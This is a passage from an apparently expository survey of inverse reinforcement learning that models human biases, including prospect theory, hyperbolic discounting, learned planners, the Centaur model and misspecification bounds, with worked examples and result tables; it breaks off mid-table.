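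$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big]$$

where $T$ is her own belief about what the action leads to, $V(s')$ is the value of carrying on from there, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Her choices are noisily rational given these values.

Inferring both $T$ and $R$ from the same behaviour would be very hard, so Reddy and colleagues first watch the person do tasks whose reward they already know. They fit the beliefs that make her actions most probable, then use those beliefs to interpret her actions on tasks whose reward is unknown. Many different beliefs can still explain her behaviour on a single task. For example, if she is trying to reach one target, her actions are consistent with believing that every button leads straight to it. Watching her head for several different targets rules this out. It can also help to assume that she expects only results that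 some button could really produce.

Reddy and colleagues simulated users with scrambled controls, so that a user who pressed "left" might move down. A standard IRL method failed to recover the users' rewards when it assumed they knew what the buttons did, but succeeded when it used the inferred beliefs. Another method, which estimated beliefs and rewards together, did better than chance but much worse than this two-step approach. Reddy and colleagues connect this result with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorems. In another simulation, a user steered as if objects had no inertia, a mistake that people make in experiments on intuitive physics, and the two-step approach correctly recovered that belief.

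Twelve people played Lunar Lander, a game in which they fire thrusters to bring a spacecraft down between two flags, and they often crashed. The best explanation for their play was that they believed the game was slower than it was, with weaker forces. To help them, the program worked out where each key press would have taken the craft in the slower game, then fired whichever thruster would bring the real craft closest to that point. Players landed successfully far more often with this help. On a seven-point scale, their agreement with "my intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

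The help clearly worked, but its success is weaker evidence about what the players believed. Someone who fully understood the physics but reacted too slowly would play much the same way and benefit from the same help. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge a related possibility, that people know the true rules but plan with simpler ones to save effort. The game's reward was known throughout, so only the simulations tested whether the method can infer what someone wants.

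### Attitudes to risk

Offered $100 for certain or an 80 per cent chance of $130, people tend to take the $100, although the gamble is worth $104 on average. Prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979, explains such choices by saying that people distort both amounts and probabilities. Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, use a later version called cumulative prospect theory. It replaces a reward $R$ with a felt value $v(R)$ and a probability $p$ with a decision weight $w(p)$:

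$$v(R) = \begin{cases} R^{a} & R \ge 0 \\ -\lambda(-R)^{b} & R < 0 \end{cases} \qquad w(p) = \frac{p^{c}}{\big(p^{c}+(1-p)^{c}\big)^{1/c}}$$

If $a$ and $b$ are below 1, each extra dollar matters less as the amount at stake grows. If $\lambda$ is above 1, a loss counts for more than a gain of the same size. If $c$ is below 1, people overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. With $c = 0.6$, an 80 per cent chance counts as about 60 per cent, so the gamble for $130 is valued at about $78 before the dollar amounts are distorted. A 5 per cent chance counts as about 13 per cent. The person then chooses noisily among the options based on their distorted values.

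Kwon and colleagues, who were mostly at Stanford, asked 30 people online to imagine approaching a yellow light in a rental car. Running a red light would mean a $500 ticket, and stopping would mean a fine for returning the car late. When the light turned red 95 per cent of the time, stopping was the better choice and most people stopped, which both noisy rationality and prospect theory predicted well. When it turned red only 5 per cent of the time, stopping was the worse choice, but most people still stopped, and only prospect theory could fit their choices. Noisy rationality never makes the worse option more likely than the better one, so it could predict that at most half of people would stop.

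In a second task, people worked with a robot arm to stack cups into either a stable tower, worth 20 points, or an unstable one, which was worth 105 points but collapsed four times in five. In the laboratory, ten people built the stable tower in 75 per cent of trials. A robot that modelled them as noisily rational reached for the cups of the unstable tower and got in their way. A robot that used prospect theory to model them helped them finish sooner and moved its arm a shorter distance.

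The unstable tower was worth 21 points on average, so people who chose the stable one gave up an average of one point. That is only mildly irrational, and when Kwon and colleagues offered drivers options with very different values, the drivers chose the better one 93 per cent of the time. The method also requires the rewards and probabilities in advance, so it predicts people's choices but does not infer what they want.

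In *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017) infer a person's attitude to risk together with what the person is trying to minimize. They use a family of risk measures from finance. The best-known measure averages only the worst outcomes, such as the worst fifth. Suppose one road to work takes 20 minutes on nine days in ten and an hour on the tenth, while another always takes 30. The first takes 24 minutes on average, but its worst fifth averages 40, so a commuter who judges roads by this measure takes the second. An observer who assumed that she cared only about average time would have to attribute her choice to some other preference, such as liking the view.

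Every measure in the family is equivalent to considering a range of possible probabilities and assuming the worst of them, so the same model also covers people who dislike not knowing the odds. The commuter, for example, behaves as though the bad day might come half the time, since half of 60 plus half of 20 is 40. In a driving simulator, ten people followed an erratic car as closely as they could without hitting it. From about a minute of each person's driving, the method reproduced styles from very cautious to risk-neutral. It also predicted the drivers better than a risk-neutral model did, especially when a collision was possible. *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2017) takes a similar approach, fitting a version of prospect theory to sequences of decisions.

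Neither theory shows that caution is a mistake. A driver who would rather lose a few minutes than worry about a ticket may be getting what she wants. If a machine treats her caution as a bias and corrects for it, it will take risks on her behalf.

### Planning in chunks

*Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cundy and Filan, 2018), written at Berkeley, models a person who chooses noisily among ready-made routines as well as single steps, and who carries out a routine reliably once she has picked it. For example, someone who needs to cross a city may choose between walking and taking a taxi without ever thinking of borrowing a friend's bicycle, which would have been quicker. The model is meant to keep a machine from concluding that she likes sitting in taxis.

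The observer sees the steps but not the routines. A driver who goes north, north and then west may have made three decisions, or a single decision to "go to work". The observer therefore has to add up the probabilities of all the ways to divide the journey into decisions. The computation grows quickly with the length of the journey. If any stretch could be a routine, a journey of ten steps can be divided in 512 ways, and one of 20 steps in more than half a million.

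Cundy and Filan simulated a taxi driver on a grid of 25 squares who knows the way to her workplace and goes there first to reach a nearby landmark. She incurs no penalty for entering some squares, perhaps because she enjoys driving through them, and the observer has to infer which ones. Standard IRL gave the true reward function a lower and lower probability as more journeys were observed, because it had to explain the same detour each time. The model with routines continued to give it a high probability. When the routines also had to be inferred, that model still gave the true reward function a probability of 0.55, compared with less than 0.03 for the standard method.

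They also used records of real people playing Wikispeedia, a game in which players follow links from one Wikipedia article to reach another. The observer sees the first few clicks and has to pick the player's target from two articles, so guessing would be right half the time. Adding routines for reaching well-known pages such as "United States" and "Europe" raised average accuracy from 62 to 66 per cent. The best fit used about 150 such routines, far more than the method could have inferred on its own. A rival system with hand-made features based on the articles' text did better, so this model leaves out most of what guides a player's clicks.

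### People who are still finding out what they like

All these models assume that the person knows her own rewards, even if she pursues them badly. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) models a person who has to discover them. A bandit problem, named after slot machines, is a repeated choice among options whose payoffs the player learns only by trying them. In each round of the assistive version, the person asks for an option, an assisting machine provides that option or another, and the person sees how good it was. The assisting machine sees only what she asks for.

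If a person already knows which breakfast she likes best and only occasionally asks for the wrong one, a machine can bring her whatever she has requested most often and will make only a limited number of mistakes, however long this continues. If she is still learning what she likes, the same policy can leave her with a worse option permanently. Suppose the café's breakfast is better than doughnuts on average but was bad the first time she tried it. She goes back to asking for doughnuts, the machine keeps bringing them, and neither finds out that the café is better. Chan and colleagues, from Berkeley and the University of Washington, prove that this can happen to a learner who always asks for whatever has been best so far. A better assistant would bring her the café's breakfast a few more times. Chan and colleagues also prove that such an assistant eventually settles on the best option if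 the person asks, most of the time, for whatever has done best on average.

A person who learns well alone isn't necessarily the easiest to help. Someone who stays with an option after a good result and switches at random after a bad one never settles on an option when alone, so her regret keeps growing in proportion to time. But a machine helping her can infer exactly how the last round went from whether she stays or switches, so it can learn as quickly as if it saw the rewards, and it can match the best possible player. In simulations with four options and 50 rounds, her regret with help was 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best unaided strategy.

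The machine's model of the person has to account for her learning. When the model treated her as already knowing the best option and sometimes choosing another by mistake, the machine's help was worse than none for four of the five kinds of learner. However, a machine trained to help one simple kind of learner, who usually takes the option that has done best so far and occasionally picks at random, also helped the other kinds that had room to improve. All the learners were programs, and Chan and colleagues note that nobody knows the true rule by which people learn.

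### When several explanations fit

A designer who takes these models one at a time will sometimes mistake one failing for another. In the walker's example, she values the café at $6/(1+kd)$ when she is at the shop door, so only the product $kd$ matters. If she discounts steeply and knows that the café is two blocks away ($k = 0.5$, $d = 2$), she values it at 3. If she discounts half as steeply but wrongly believes that it is four blocks away ($k = 0.25$, $d = 4$), she also values it at 3. She goes into the shop in both cases, but in the first she would welcome a route that avoids it, and in the second she needs a map to correct her belief about the distance.

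Inferring everything together avoids this error but creates other problems. Ten biases with five possible strengths each make almost ten million combinations, and the machine has to consider all of them for every reward function. A flexible model can also overfit by treating chance patterns in a small sample as features of the person, and Kwon and colleagues warn of this risk in their own model. One bias may also change the behaviour that reveals another. In *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (2021), the person in the assistive bandit avoids uncertain options, and the machine can see how variable each option is. Her risk aversion makes her explore differently from an ordinary learner, which introduces errors that the paper leaves to future work.

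The list of biases also has no obvious end. Evans and colleagues mention framing effects, in which the wording of a choice changes how people see it, but their model does not include them. If the true cause of a person's behaviour is missing from the list, the machine will attribute the behaviour to something that is on it. Some researchers therefore try to learn from data how people depart from rationality, instead of listing the biases in advance.

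A wrong attribution is more dangerous here than with noisy rationality, which assumes that people usually want what they most often choose. A model of bias allows a machine to infer the opposite. From the diner's three outings, the program of Evans and colleagues calculates a 59 per cent probability that she prefers the café. A machine that acted on that result would keep her away from the doughnuts she chose on two of the three outings and, according to the same calculation, would have a 41 per cent chance of overriding a real preference.

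Observing more visits may not correct the error. If the machine's model assumes that temptation draws the walker in equally often whatever she prefers, her purchases are no evidence that she really likes doughnuts. The machine has to use other evidence, such as what she orders the night before or what she says when it asks her.

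## Learning how people decide from data

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of a graduate student to show the danger of assuming the wrong bias. The student starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. An observer who assumes noisy rationality can't tell whether she underestimated the work and wanted to finish sooner, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. An observer who assumes hyperbolic discounting might conclude that she enjoys writing through the night. A machine that drew this conclusion might delete her draft so that she could enjoy writing it again.

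Shah and his co-authors, all at Berkeley, tested a system that uses a neural network to learn the whole human model from behaviour, instead of choosing a bias from a list.

### A planner that runs in both directions

The network takes a map and a reward function and returns a policy. It is a *value iteration network*, whose design copies a standard planning method called value iteration. This method first gives every square on the map a value equal to its reward. It then repeatedly resets each square's value to its reward plus the discounted value of the best square within reach. After enough rounds the values reflect distant rewards, and a good planner heads for the neighbouring square with the highest value.

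In each round, the network applies the same small set of weights at every square to calculate the value of each action there, then keeps the largest value. The weights are adjustable, so the network can learn to plan in a distorted way, such as by overestimating the chance that a step will succeed.

Gradient descent, a training method, adjusts numbers in small steps to reduce the mismatch between the network's policy and the person's. If the person's rewards are known, it can adjust only the network's weights until the network plans as she does. If the way she plans is known, the weights can stay fixed while it adjusts the rewards. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that a person's behavior doesn't determine both her rewards and her way of planning without further assumptions. Shah and colleagues therefore assume that a person plans in the same way on similar tasks, and they add one of two further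 assumptions.

Their first algorithm requires the person's rewards to be known on some tasks. It learned how she plans from 7,000 of these, then inferred her rewards on 1,000 others. Daniel Filan, who later interviewed Shah for the podcast AXRP, pointed out that an experimenter can come close to knowing people's rewards by paying them in lottery tickets. Two tickets give twice the chance of the same prize, so they are worth exactly twice as much as one to anybody who maximises expected value.

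The second algorithm has no known rewards and instead assumes that the person is close to optimal. It simulates 7,000 optimal policies, trains the network to reproduce them, and uses that network to make a first estimate of her rewards. It then adjusts the network's weights and the estimated rewards together to fit 8,000 of her policies. Because it starts from a rational planner, it is unlikely to end up with one that minimises reward.

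### What the simulations showed

The experiment simulated people with programs that moved around 14-by-14 grids, where seven squares carried a reward or penalty and steps sometimes slipped sideways. One program planned perfectly. Two were hyperbolic discounters, one naive and one sophisticated. An overconfident program walked close to dangerous squares because it underestimated the chance of slipping, while an underconfident one took long detours around them. A myopic program looked only a few steps ahead and missed larger rewards further away. Each program also had a noisy version, for a total of 12.

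Shah and colleagues scored an inferred reward function by having a perfect planner optimize it and measuring the percentage of the best possible true reward that the planner collected. The table gives the average percentage for the 12 programs and the individual percentages for three of them.

| Human model | Average | Optimal | Naive discounter | Noisy naive discounter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained to be optimal | 67.0 | 87.3 | 86.4 | 52.8 |
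| Network trained to be noisily rational | 79.7 | 73.9 | 74.4 | 77.3 |
| Network learned from known rewards | 89.5 | 86.9 | 91.1 | 98.5 |
| Network learned from a near-optimal start | 86.4 | 88.5 | 87.5 | 75.8 |
| Network learned without either assumption | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Exact planner, assumed optimal | 71.9 | 98.1 | 96.1 | 47.7 |

Learning the planner worked better on average than both fixed assumptions, and knowing some rewards helped surprisingly little. Without either extra assumption, the machine did about as well as picking a reward function at random.

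The last row shows that the score for the optimal program rose from 86.9 to 98.1 when Shah and colleagues replaced the network with an exact planning calculation. The network therefore lowered the score by about 11 points, slightly more than the 10 points that the better learning method gained, on average, over assuming noisy rationality. In the interview, Shah said that his network probably didn't plan far enough ahead to represent optimal planning exactly.

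Shah and colleagues describe the benefit of learning as "dwarfed" by the loss from approximate planning, which is too strong for these averages. The exact planner clearly does better on the six programs without noise, averaging 96 per cent against 87 for the known-rewards method, even though the exact planner wrongly treats five of them as optimal. On the six noisy programs, it averages only 48 per cent, against 92. The comparison leaves out the obvious rival, an exact planner that expects some noise. The score is also forgiving, because a machine needs to do little more than find the most valuable square to score well.

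A further test measured how well each method predicted the programs' actions after the walls had moved. For the optimal program, the network that was learned without extra assumptions was the most accurate, at 72 per cent, followed by the known-rewards method at 62 per cent and the exact planner at 26 per cent. This ranking is the reverse of their ranking for finding the reward. Low accuracy can be harmless, because several actions are often equally good, but high accuracy does not show that a method has found the reward, since the most accurate method found almost none of it. That method's reward score was 2.6 for every program, which suggests that the network's weights accounted for the behaviour without relying on the inferred rewards.

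Shah and colleagues concluded that, for the foreseeable future, machines need a middle ground between flexible learning and what psychologists already know about human biases. Shah later became more sympathetic to noisy rationality. He told Filan that a human model mainly has to give every action some probability and better actions a higher one. He called noisy rationality "a pretty reasonable model" that does both. He still expected it to need more data than a correct model, and thought it would probably go wrong when people make systematic mistakes. He said he was "not at all convinced" that his paper would matter for aligning very advanced AI. An assistant asked to design a city would learn much more from reading, surveys and checking its plans with people than from watching them.

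### Starting from a psychological theory

*Cognitive model priors* are one form of the middle ground. In *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (2019), Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues, including Griffiths and Russell, start a network from a psychological theory and then use human data to correct it. They studied choices between gambles, such as getting $0 for certain or taking an even chance of winning or losing $100.

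Their starting theory was BEAST, a model that had done well in a competition to predict such choices. In BEAST, a person prefers gamble A to gamble B if

$$[\mathrm{BEV}_A - \mathrm{BEV}_B] + [\mathrm{ST}_A - \mathrm{ST}_B] + e > 0$$

The first bracket is the difference between her best estimates of the two expected values, and $e$ is random error. The second bracket comes from imagining possible outcomes in ways that can mislead her. She may expect the worst outcome of each gamble, treat all outcomes as equally likely, consider only whether she would win or lose, or try to avoid immediate regret.

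Bourgin and colleagues generated about 100,000 gambling problems and calculated BEAST's prediction for each. They first trained a network to reproduce these predictions, which required no human participants. They then trained it further on the small set of real human choices, in steps small enough to preserve most of what it had learned from BEAST.

The 2015 competition had 90 problems, 30 of them reserved for testing. Entrants had to predict what share of people would choose each gamble. Given only the numbers that participants saw, ordinary machine-learning methods had mean squared errors between 0.055 and 0.074, so their predictions were typically off by 23 to 27 percentage points. BEAST's error was 0.0099, or about 10 points, and the pre-trained network's was 0.0053, or about 7. On the larger 2018 competition, the pre-trained network's error was 16 per cent below that of the winning entry,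 which members of the same team had submitted.

Thirty test problems are too few for a reliable ranking, so Bourgin and colleagues also collected choices13k, a dataset of 242,879 judgements on 13,006 problems. With 1 per cent of the training data, roughly 100 problems, the pre-trained network had an error of 0.016 and an untrained one 0.039. With all of it, the errors were nearly equal, at 0.00945 and 0.00947. A good theory can thus make up for a lack of data, which an assistant would face when meeting somebody new. But these networks predict what share of a group will choose a gamble, while an assistant has to work out what one person wants.

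In 2021 Joshua Peterson and colleagues published a study based on the same dataset, *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, in *Science*. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) summarises the study as showing that simple machine-learning models can capture people's risky choices. The model Peterson and colleagues proposed can combine more than one way of weighting probabilities. If people do switch between ways of weighting them, a bias measured on one set of gambles may not carry over to another. Shah's methods depend on biases carrying over.

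### Centaur

Gambles are a small part of what people decide about. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) presents Centaur, a single model meant to cover many more kinds of decision. The team, led from the Helmholtz Center in Munich and again including Griffiths and Peterson, rewrote 160 psychology experiments as text to make a dataset called Psych-101. It holds 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people in tasks that involve memory, learning, planning and gambling. The team trained Llama 3.1, an open language model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, to predict each participant's next response. They left the original parameters unchanged and trained a set of added ones, equal in number to 0.15 per cent of the originals.

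Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on the tenth of participants they had held back. Their measure was the negative log-likelihood, which is lower when a model gives more probability to what people actually did:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi(a_i \mid s_i)$$

Here $\pi(a_i \mid s_i)$ is the probability that the model gave to response $a_i$ in situation $s_i$. Centaur scored 0.44, existing psychological models averaged 0.56, and Llama without the extra training scored 0.58. These scores correspond to a typical (geometric mean) probability of about 64, 57 and 56 per cent for the response that people gave. Where the team had built a specialised model for an experiment, Centaur beat it in all but one case. Centaur also did better than Llama on an experiment with a new cover story, on a slot-machine task with three options, and on logical reasoning. The training data included no slot-machine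 tasks with exactly three options and no logical reasoning.

The comparison put the older models at a disadvantage because Binz and colleagues fitted them with one set of parameters for everyone. Psychologists usually fit these models to each person separately, as Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) note in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*.

Namazova and colleagues' main criticism is that predicting a person's next choice is much easier than behaving like a person. Suppose someone chooses between two slot machines 100 times and switches once, shortly after the better machine becomes the worse one. A rule that always repeats the previous choice predicts 98 of the 99 later choices correctly, but it never switches when it plays alone. When the researchers had Centaur play a similar task alone, it adapted only weakly to the change, and in some runs not at all. Llama predicted the choices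 less well but adapted more convincingly. In a card-sorting test outside its training data, Centaur made many more errors than people do, both by sticking to an old rule and by losing track of the current one.

A simple learning program generated the choices to be predicted in the slot-machine task, so that result is weaker evidence about people than the card-sorting one. The two teams also disagree about a third task, in which players should explore more when they have more turns left. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur, playing alone, earned about as much as people and explored to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues looked at how choices changed from turn to turn, and found that Centaur missed the effect of the number of turns. Both can be right, since similar totals can come from different behaviour. The difference matters for an assistant that plans several steps ahead by simulating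 its user. The imitation model in the Minecraft study had a similar weakness, as it predicted people well but built poorly.

Other critics question how Centaur arrives at its predictions. University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* describes tests in which the model's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* covers a newer study suggesting that Centaur had mainly memorised patterns. Centaur's developers had not responded to the outlet before publication. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur leads towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that matching people's outputs can't show that a system reaches them as people do. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) is more favourable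 and proposes using models like Centaur to generate artificial data for trying out experiments and theories, provided that researchers keep checking them against people.

Even a perfect version of Centaur would not show whether the walker wants the doughnuts she buys. The score $L$ depends only on the policy $\pi$, so it can't distinguish her preferences from her mistakes.

A predictor can still help people find the answer. Binz and colleagues used Centaur to improve a theory of how people choose between two products, each rated by four experts of differing reliability. DeepSeek-R1, a language model that reasons in text, proposed that people count the positive ratings and follow the best expert only to break a tie. The team then looked for choices that Centaur predicted but this rule did not. In all of them, people had picked the product with fewer positive ratings because a better expert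 liked it. A weighted average of the two rules fitted about as well as Centaur, scoring 71.7 to Centaur's 72.5 on a measure where lower is better. The original rule had scored 181.7. People can read the improved rule, unlike Centaur's billions of parameters, and argue about which parts of it reflect a preference and which a shortcut.

The datasets could also supply the tasks with known rewards that Shah's first algorithm needs, since many experiments give people points or money. But the algorithm assumes that people plan in the same way across tasks. Shah and colleagues called this a strong assumption, because people probably have different rules of thumb for different kinds of task.

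### Language models that overrate people

Most assistants in use are general language models with no special training on psychology experiments, so any model of people they have comes from their ordinary training. Liu and colleagues, a mostly Princeton group that includes Griffiths and Peterson, tried to find out what that model is by asking five language models from 2024 what a person would choose when offered the gambles in choices13k.

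When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions of people's choices correlated at 0.94 with always choosing the gamble of higher expected value. People's real choices correlated at only 0.48 with that rule and at 0.61 with GPT-4o's predictions. Larger models' predictions assumed more rationality than smaller models' did. Without step-by-step reasoning, the predictions assumed less rationality but were mostly no more accurate. GPT-4-Turbo's answers looked like a mixture of correct calculation and ignoring the probabilities. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of monkeys, its answers came closer to what people had done.

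They suggest that the training text may be partly the cause, because editors remove mistakes from books and articles before publication. Further training on people's choices can correct the predictions. An earlier language model that Binz and Eric Schulz trained on choices13k predicted about as well as the simple models of Peterson and colleagues.

Newer work has mostly studied how language models make their own choices, rather than how they expect people to choose. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) found that the models' overall choice rates were similar to people's, but came from a strong tendency to follow the most recent results, which people did not share. According to *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), models that reason before answering are consistently more rational than those that don't, and maximise expected gains unless told otherwise.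 Better reasoning alone therefore seems unlikely to make a model's choices more like a person's, though these papers don't show what the latest models would predict about people.

Liu and colleagues also tested how well GPT-4o infers preferences from choices, as an assistant needs to do. They used an earlier psychology experiment in which participants saw 47 decisions by somebody else, each a choice among bundles of sweets. Participants ranked the decisions by how strongly each suggested that the person liked a particular sweet. Choosing that sweet alone over two others together, for example, is stronger evidence than taking it when nothing else was on offer. GPT-4o's ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with people's, and 0.87 in a harder version with electric shocks instead of sweets.

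This result is less of a success than it looks, because the participants' own rankings had a correlation of 0.98 with those of a model that assumes noisy rationality. People interpret each other's choices as more rational than they are, and GPT-4o does the same. If a user finds an assistant's inference about someone else sensible, her approval is weak evidence that the inference is right, because she and the assistant probably share the same mistaken model of people.

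## What happens when the model of the person is wrong

A machine with a mistaken model of people will still draw conclusions from their choices, possibly with high confidence. *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Steinhardt and Evans, 2017) explains why. An IRL method looks for the reward function that best predicts the observed behaviour. If its human model leaves out the real cause of that behaviour, the method can improve its predictions only by changing the reward function, so it infers the wrong one.

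Suppose the walker prefers the café but gives in to temptation and enters the doughnut shop on 60 mornings in 100. The machine assumes noisy rationality with $\beta = 1$ and a difference in value of 1, so it expects a doughnut lover to go in on 73 per cent of mornings and a café lover on 27 per cent. Her actual rate of 60 per cent is closer to the doughnut lover's. After ten mornings with six visits, the machine's odds that she prefers doughnuts are about 7 to 1. After 100 mornings with 60 visits, they are about 485 million to 1. More data makes the machine more confident because Bayesian updating favours the best-fitting of the available explanations, even when all of them are wrong.

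The model can also leave out a person's lack of information. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, an observer who assumes she knew its hours infers that she wanted a walk. Similarly, an observer who doesn't account for forgetting infers that someone who keeps resetting her passwords likes doing so.

Steinhardt and Evans simulated a procrastinator called Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task and does it on the last day. They inferred her preferences using two models, one that treated her as optimal apart from an unknown amount of noise and another that also allowed for hyperbolic discounting. After she had waited six days, the noise-only model gave a very high probability that she didn't care enough about the task to do it. The model with discounting never gave this a high probability. When Alice finished on the ninth day, the noise-only estimate jumped back to about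 where it had started, because that model could explain the whole sequence only as very erratic behaviour. An assistant relying on the noise-only model might have cancelled the task on day six.

### Eight simulated biases

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured how much harm a wrong model does. They used simulated people because researchers can't assign a bias to a real person, and can't check an inferred reward function without already knowing the true one. A perfectly rational person in their simulations plans with the *Bellman equation*, which defines the value of a state as

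$$V(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big]$$

Here $P$ gives the probability of each next state and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Chan and colleagues created each bias by altering one part of the equation, and included a parameter to adjust the bias's strength.

| Part altered | Bias | What the simulated person does |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum over actions | Noisy rationality | Picks better actions more often, but not always |
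| Probabilities | Illusion of control | Overrates the likeliest result of each action |
| Probabilities | Optimism or pessimism | Overrates the chance of good results, or of bad ones |
| Reward | Prospect bias | Responds less and less to larger amounts, and may weigh losses more than gains |
| Sum of present and future reward | Extremal | Cares about the best moment instead of the total |
| Discounting | Myopic discounting | Discounts future rewards too steeply |
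| Discounting | Short horizon | Ignores everything beyond a fixed number of steps |
| Discounting | Hyperbolic discounting | Discounts steeply at first and more gently later |

In one set of experiments, a machine used exact Bayesian inference to infer a person's reward function from up to 30 steps of behaviour. The experiments used 20 small random worlds, each with ten states, two actions and 64 possible reward functions. When the machine assumed noisy rationality but the person had another bias, it could do worse than if it had ignored her behaviour and kept its prior. In a small grid, for example, a short-sighted person takes a nearby reward because she doesn't look far enough ahead to notice a larger one. A machine that assumes she considered both infers that the nearby reward is worth almost as much to her as the distant one, or more.

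An approximately correct model was often good enough. In many cases, a machine given the type of bias but not its strength still did much better than one that assumed noisy rationality. So did a machine that modeled a short horizon as steep discounting, or the reverse. Shah and colleagues had gained much less by learning biases from data, but their network could plan only approximately, while these simulations planned exactly.

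Surprisingly, when the machine had the correct model of the person, it could learn more from a biased person than from a perfectly rational one. Every bias except prospect bias helped at some strength. However, Chan and colleagues compared the best setting of each bias with rationality, and many other settings made inference worse, especially the extreme ones. The result therefore doesn't show that the biases people actually have help inference.

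Suppose a machine watches a guest who is regularly offered tea, which is worth 1, 2 or 3 more to her than having nothing. If she is perfectly rational, she accepts every time, so the machine never learns which number is right. If she is noisily rational with $\beta = 1$, she accepts 73, 88 or 95 per cent of the time, so how often she accepts shows how much she values tea. Chan and colleagues used a choice like this to prove that a noisily rational person's policy can reveal her reward completely when a rational person's policy reveals nothing about it. But the machine needs the right value of $\beta$. If she accepts 88 per cent of the time and the machine wrongly assumes $\beta = 2$, it infers that tea is worth 1 to her instead of 2.

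The tea example involves only random noise, but a driving simulation showed the same effect with a systematic bias. The simulated driver had to merge between two cars, and the machine had to infer which of four weights she gave to keeping up her speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever the weight, and the geometric mean of the probability the machine assigned to the true weight was 25 per cent, no better than guessing. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead would leave the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed. Their behaviour was more informative because their mistakes depended on what they wanted, and the figure rose to 50 per cent. Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot, but leave tests with real people to later work.

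### Whether small errors stay small

Nobody is likely to write an exact model of a person, so it matters whether a nearly correct model leads to a nearly correct reward function. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved that it doesn't always, and gave conditions under which it does.

Their bad case requires a very odd person. Suppose she likes a cool room and tends to choose low settings on a heating dial, but is a billion times more likely than the machine's model predicts to choose a setting in the top trillionth of the dial. She still does this only about six times in 10,000, so the model is almost exactly right about her. But if the machine sees only one choice, and it falls in that top trillionth, the machine infers that she likes as much heat as possible.

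Hong and colleagues proved that such a person exists for any task with continuous actions, any assumed human model and any set of observed choices, however small the permitted error in the model. They consider her unlikely in practice because her quirk has to coincide with the actions the machine observes.

Their reassuring result assumes *strong log-concavity*. As a reward parameter rises, the logarithm of each action's probability has to curve downwards everywhere by at least some amount $c$. An action that has started to become less likely can't then become more likely again. For example, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding never sends her back to vanilla. Under this assumption,

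$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_s\big[D(\pi^* \,\|\, \tilde\pi)\big]$$

where $\tilde\theta$ holds the inferred reward parameters and $\theta^*$ the true ones. $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between how the person acts, $\pi^*$, and how the model predicts she will act, $\tilde\pi$, averaged over the situations she gets into. Halving the model's error halves the bound on the squared error in the reward.

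The strength of the bound depends on $c$. In a choice between two options with $\beta = 1$, let $\theta$ be the difference in their values. If $\theta$ must lie between $-1$ and $1$, $2/c$ is about 10. If it can lie anywhere between $-5$ and $5$, $2/c$ is about 300, because a person almost always picks the better option when the difference is near 5, so their choices reveal little about its exact size.

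The formula can also be loose for particular biases. Hong and colleagues bound the divergence that a wrong discount factor can cause. If a person has five actions, rewards of up to 3 and a discount factor of 0.98, but the model uses 0.97, the bound is 500, which is far too large to guarantee anything useful.

Ordinary behaviour can violate log-concavity. Suppose the cheapest and most expensive restaurants in a town are on the high street, and the mid-priced ones are elsewhere. As a diner's taste for luxury grows, she goes to the high street, then avoids it, then returns. Hong and colleagues give a similar example on a grid of nine squares. They warn that someone who relies on the bound when its assumption fails could make catastrophic errors without knowing it.

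In simulations by Hong and colleagues, small errors in the human model led to small errors in the inferred reward. The simulated people had false beliefs about the effects of their actions, were short-sighted or were still learning the task. The researchers also recorded ten real people playing Lunar Lander and trained a program to imitate the group. The players often crashed because they didn't allow properly for gravity. The researchers then changed the machine's human model in steps, from a near-perfect pilot to this imitation, and with each step the machine got better at inferring where the players were trying to land.

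This test is easier than the problem it represents. Each step mixed more of the correct answer into the model, but a researcher who adds one bias at a time doesn't know whether the model is getting closer to real people. The machine also had to infer only one number, the position of the landing pad.

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) at Oxford worked out which errors in a human model are harmless by two standards, assuming unlimited data. The weaker standard requires the inferred reward function to have the same best policies as the true reward function, and the stricter standard also requires it to rank all other policies in the same order.

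| Assumed human model | Errors that leave the best policies correct | Errors that leave the whole ranking correct |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect rationality | None | None (even a correct model doesn't reveal the ranking) |
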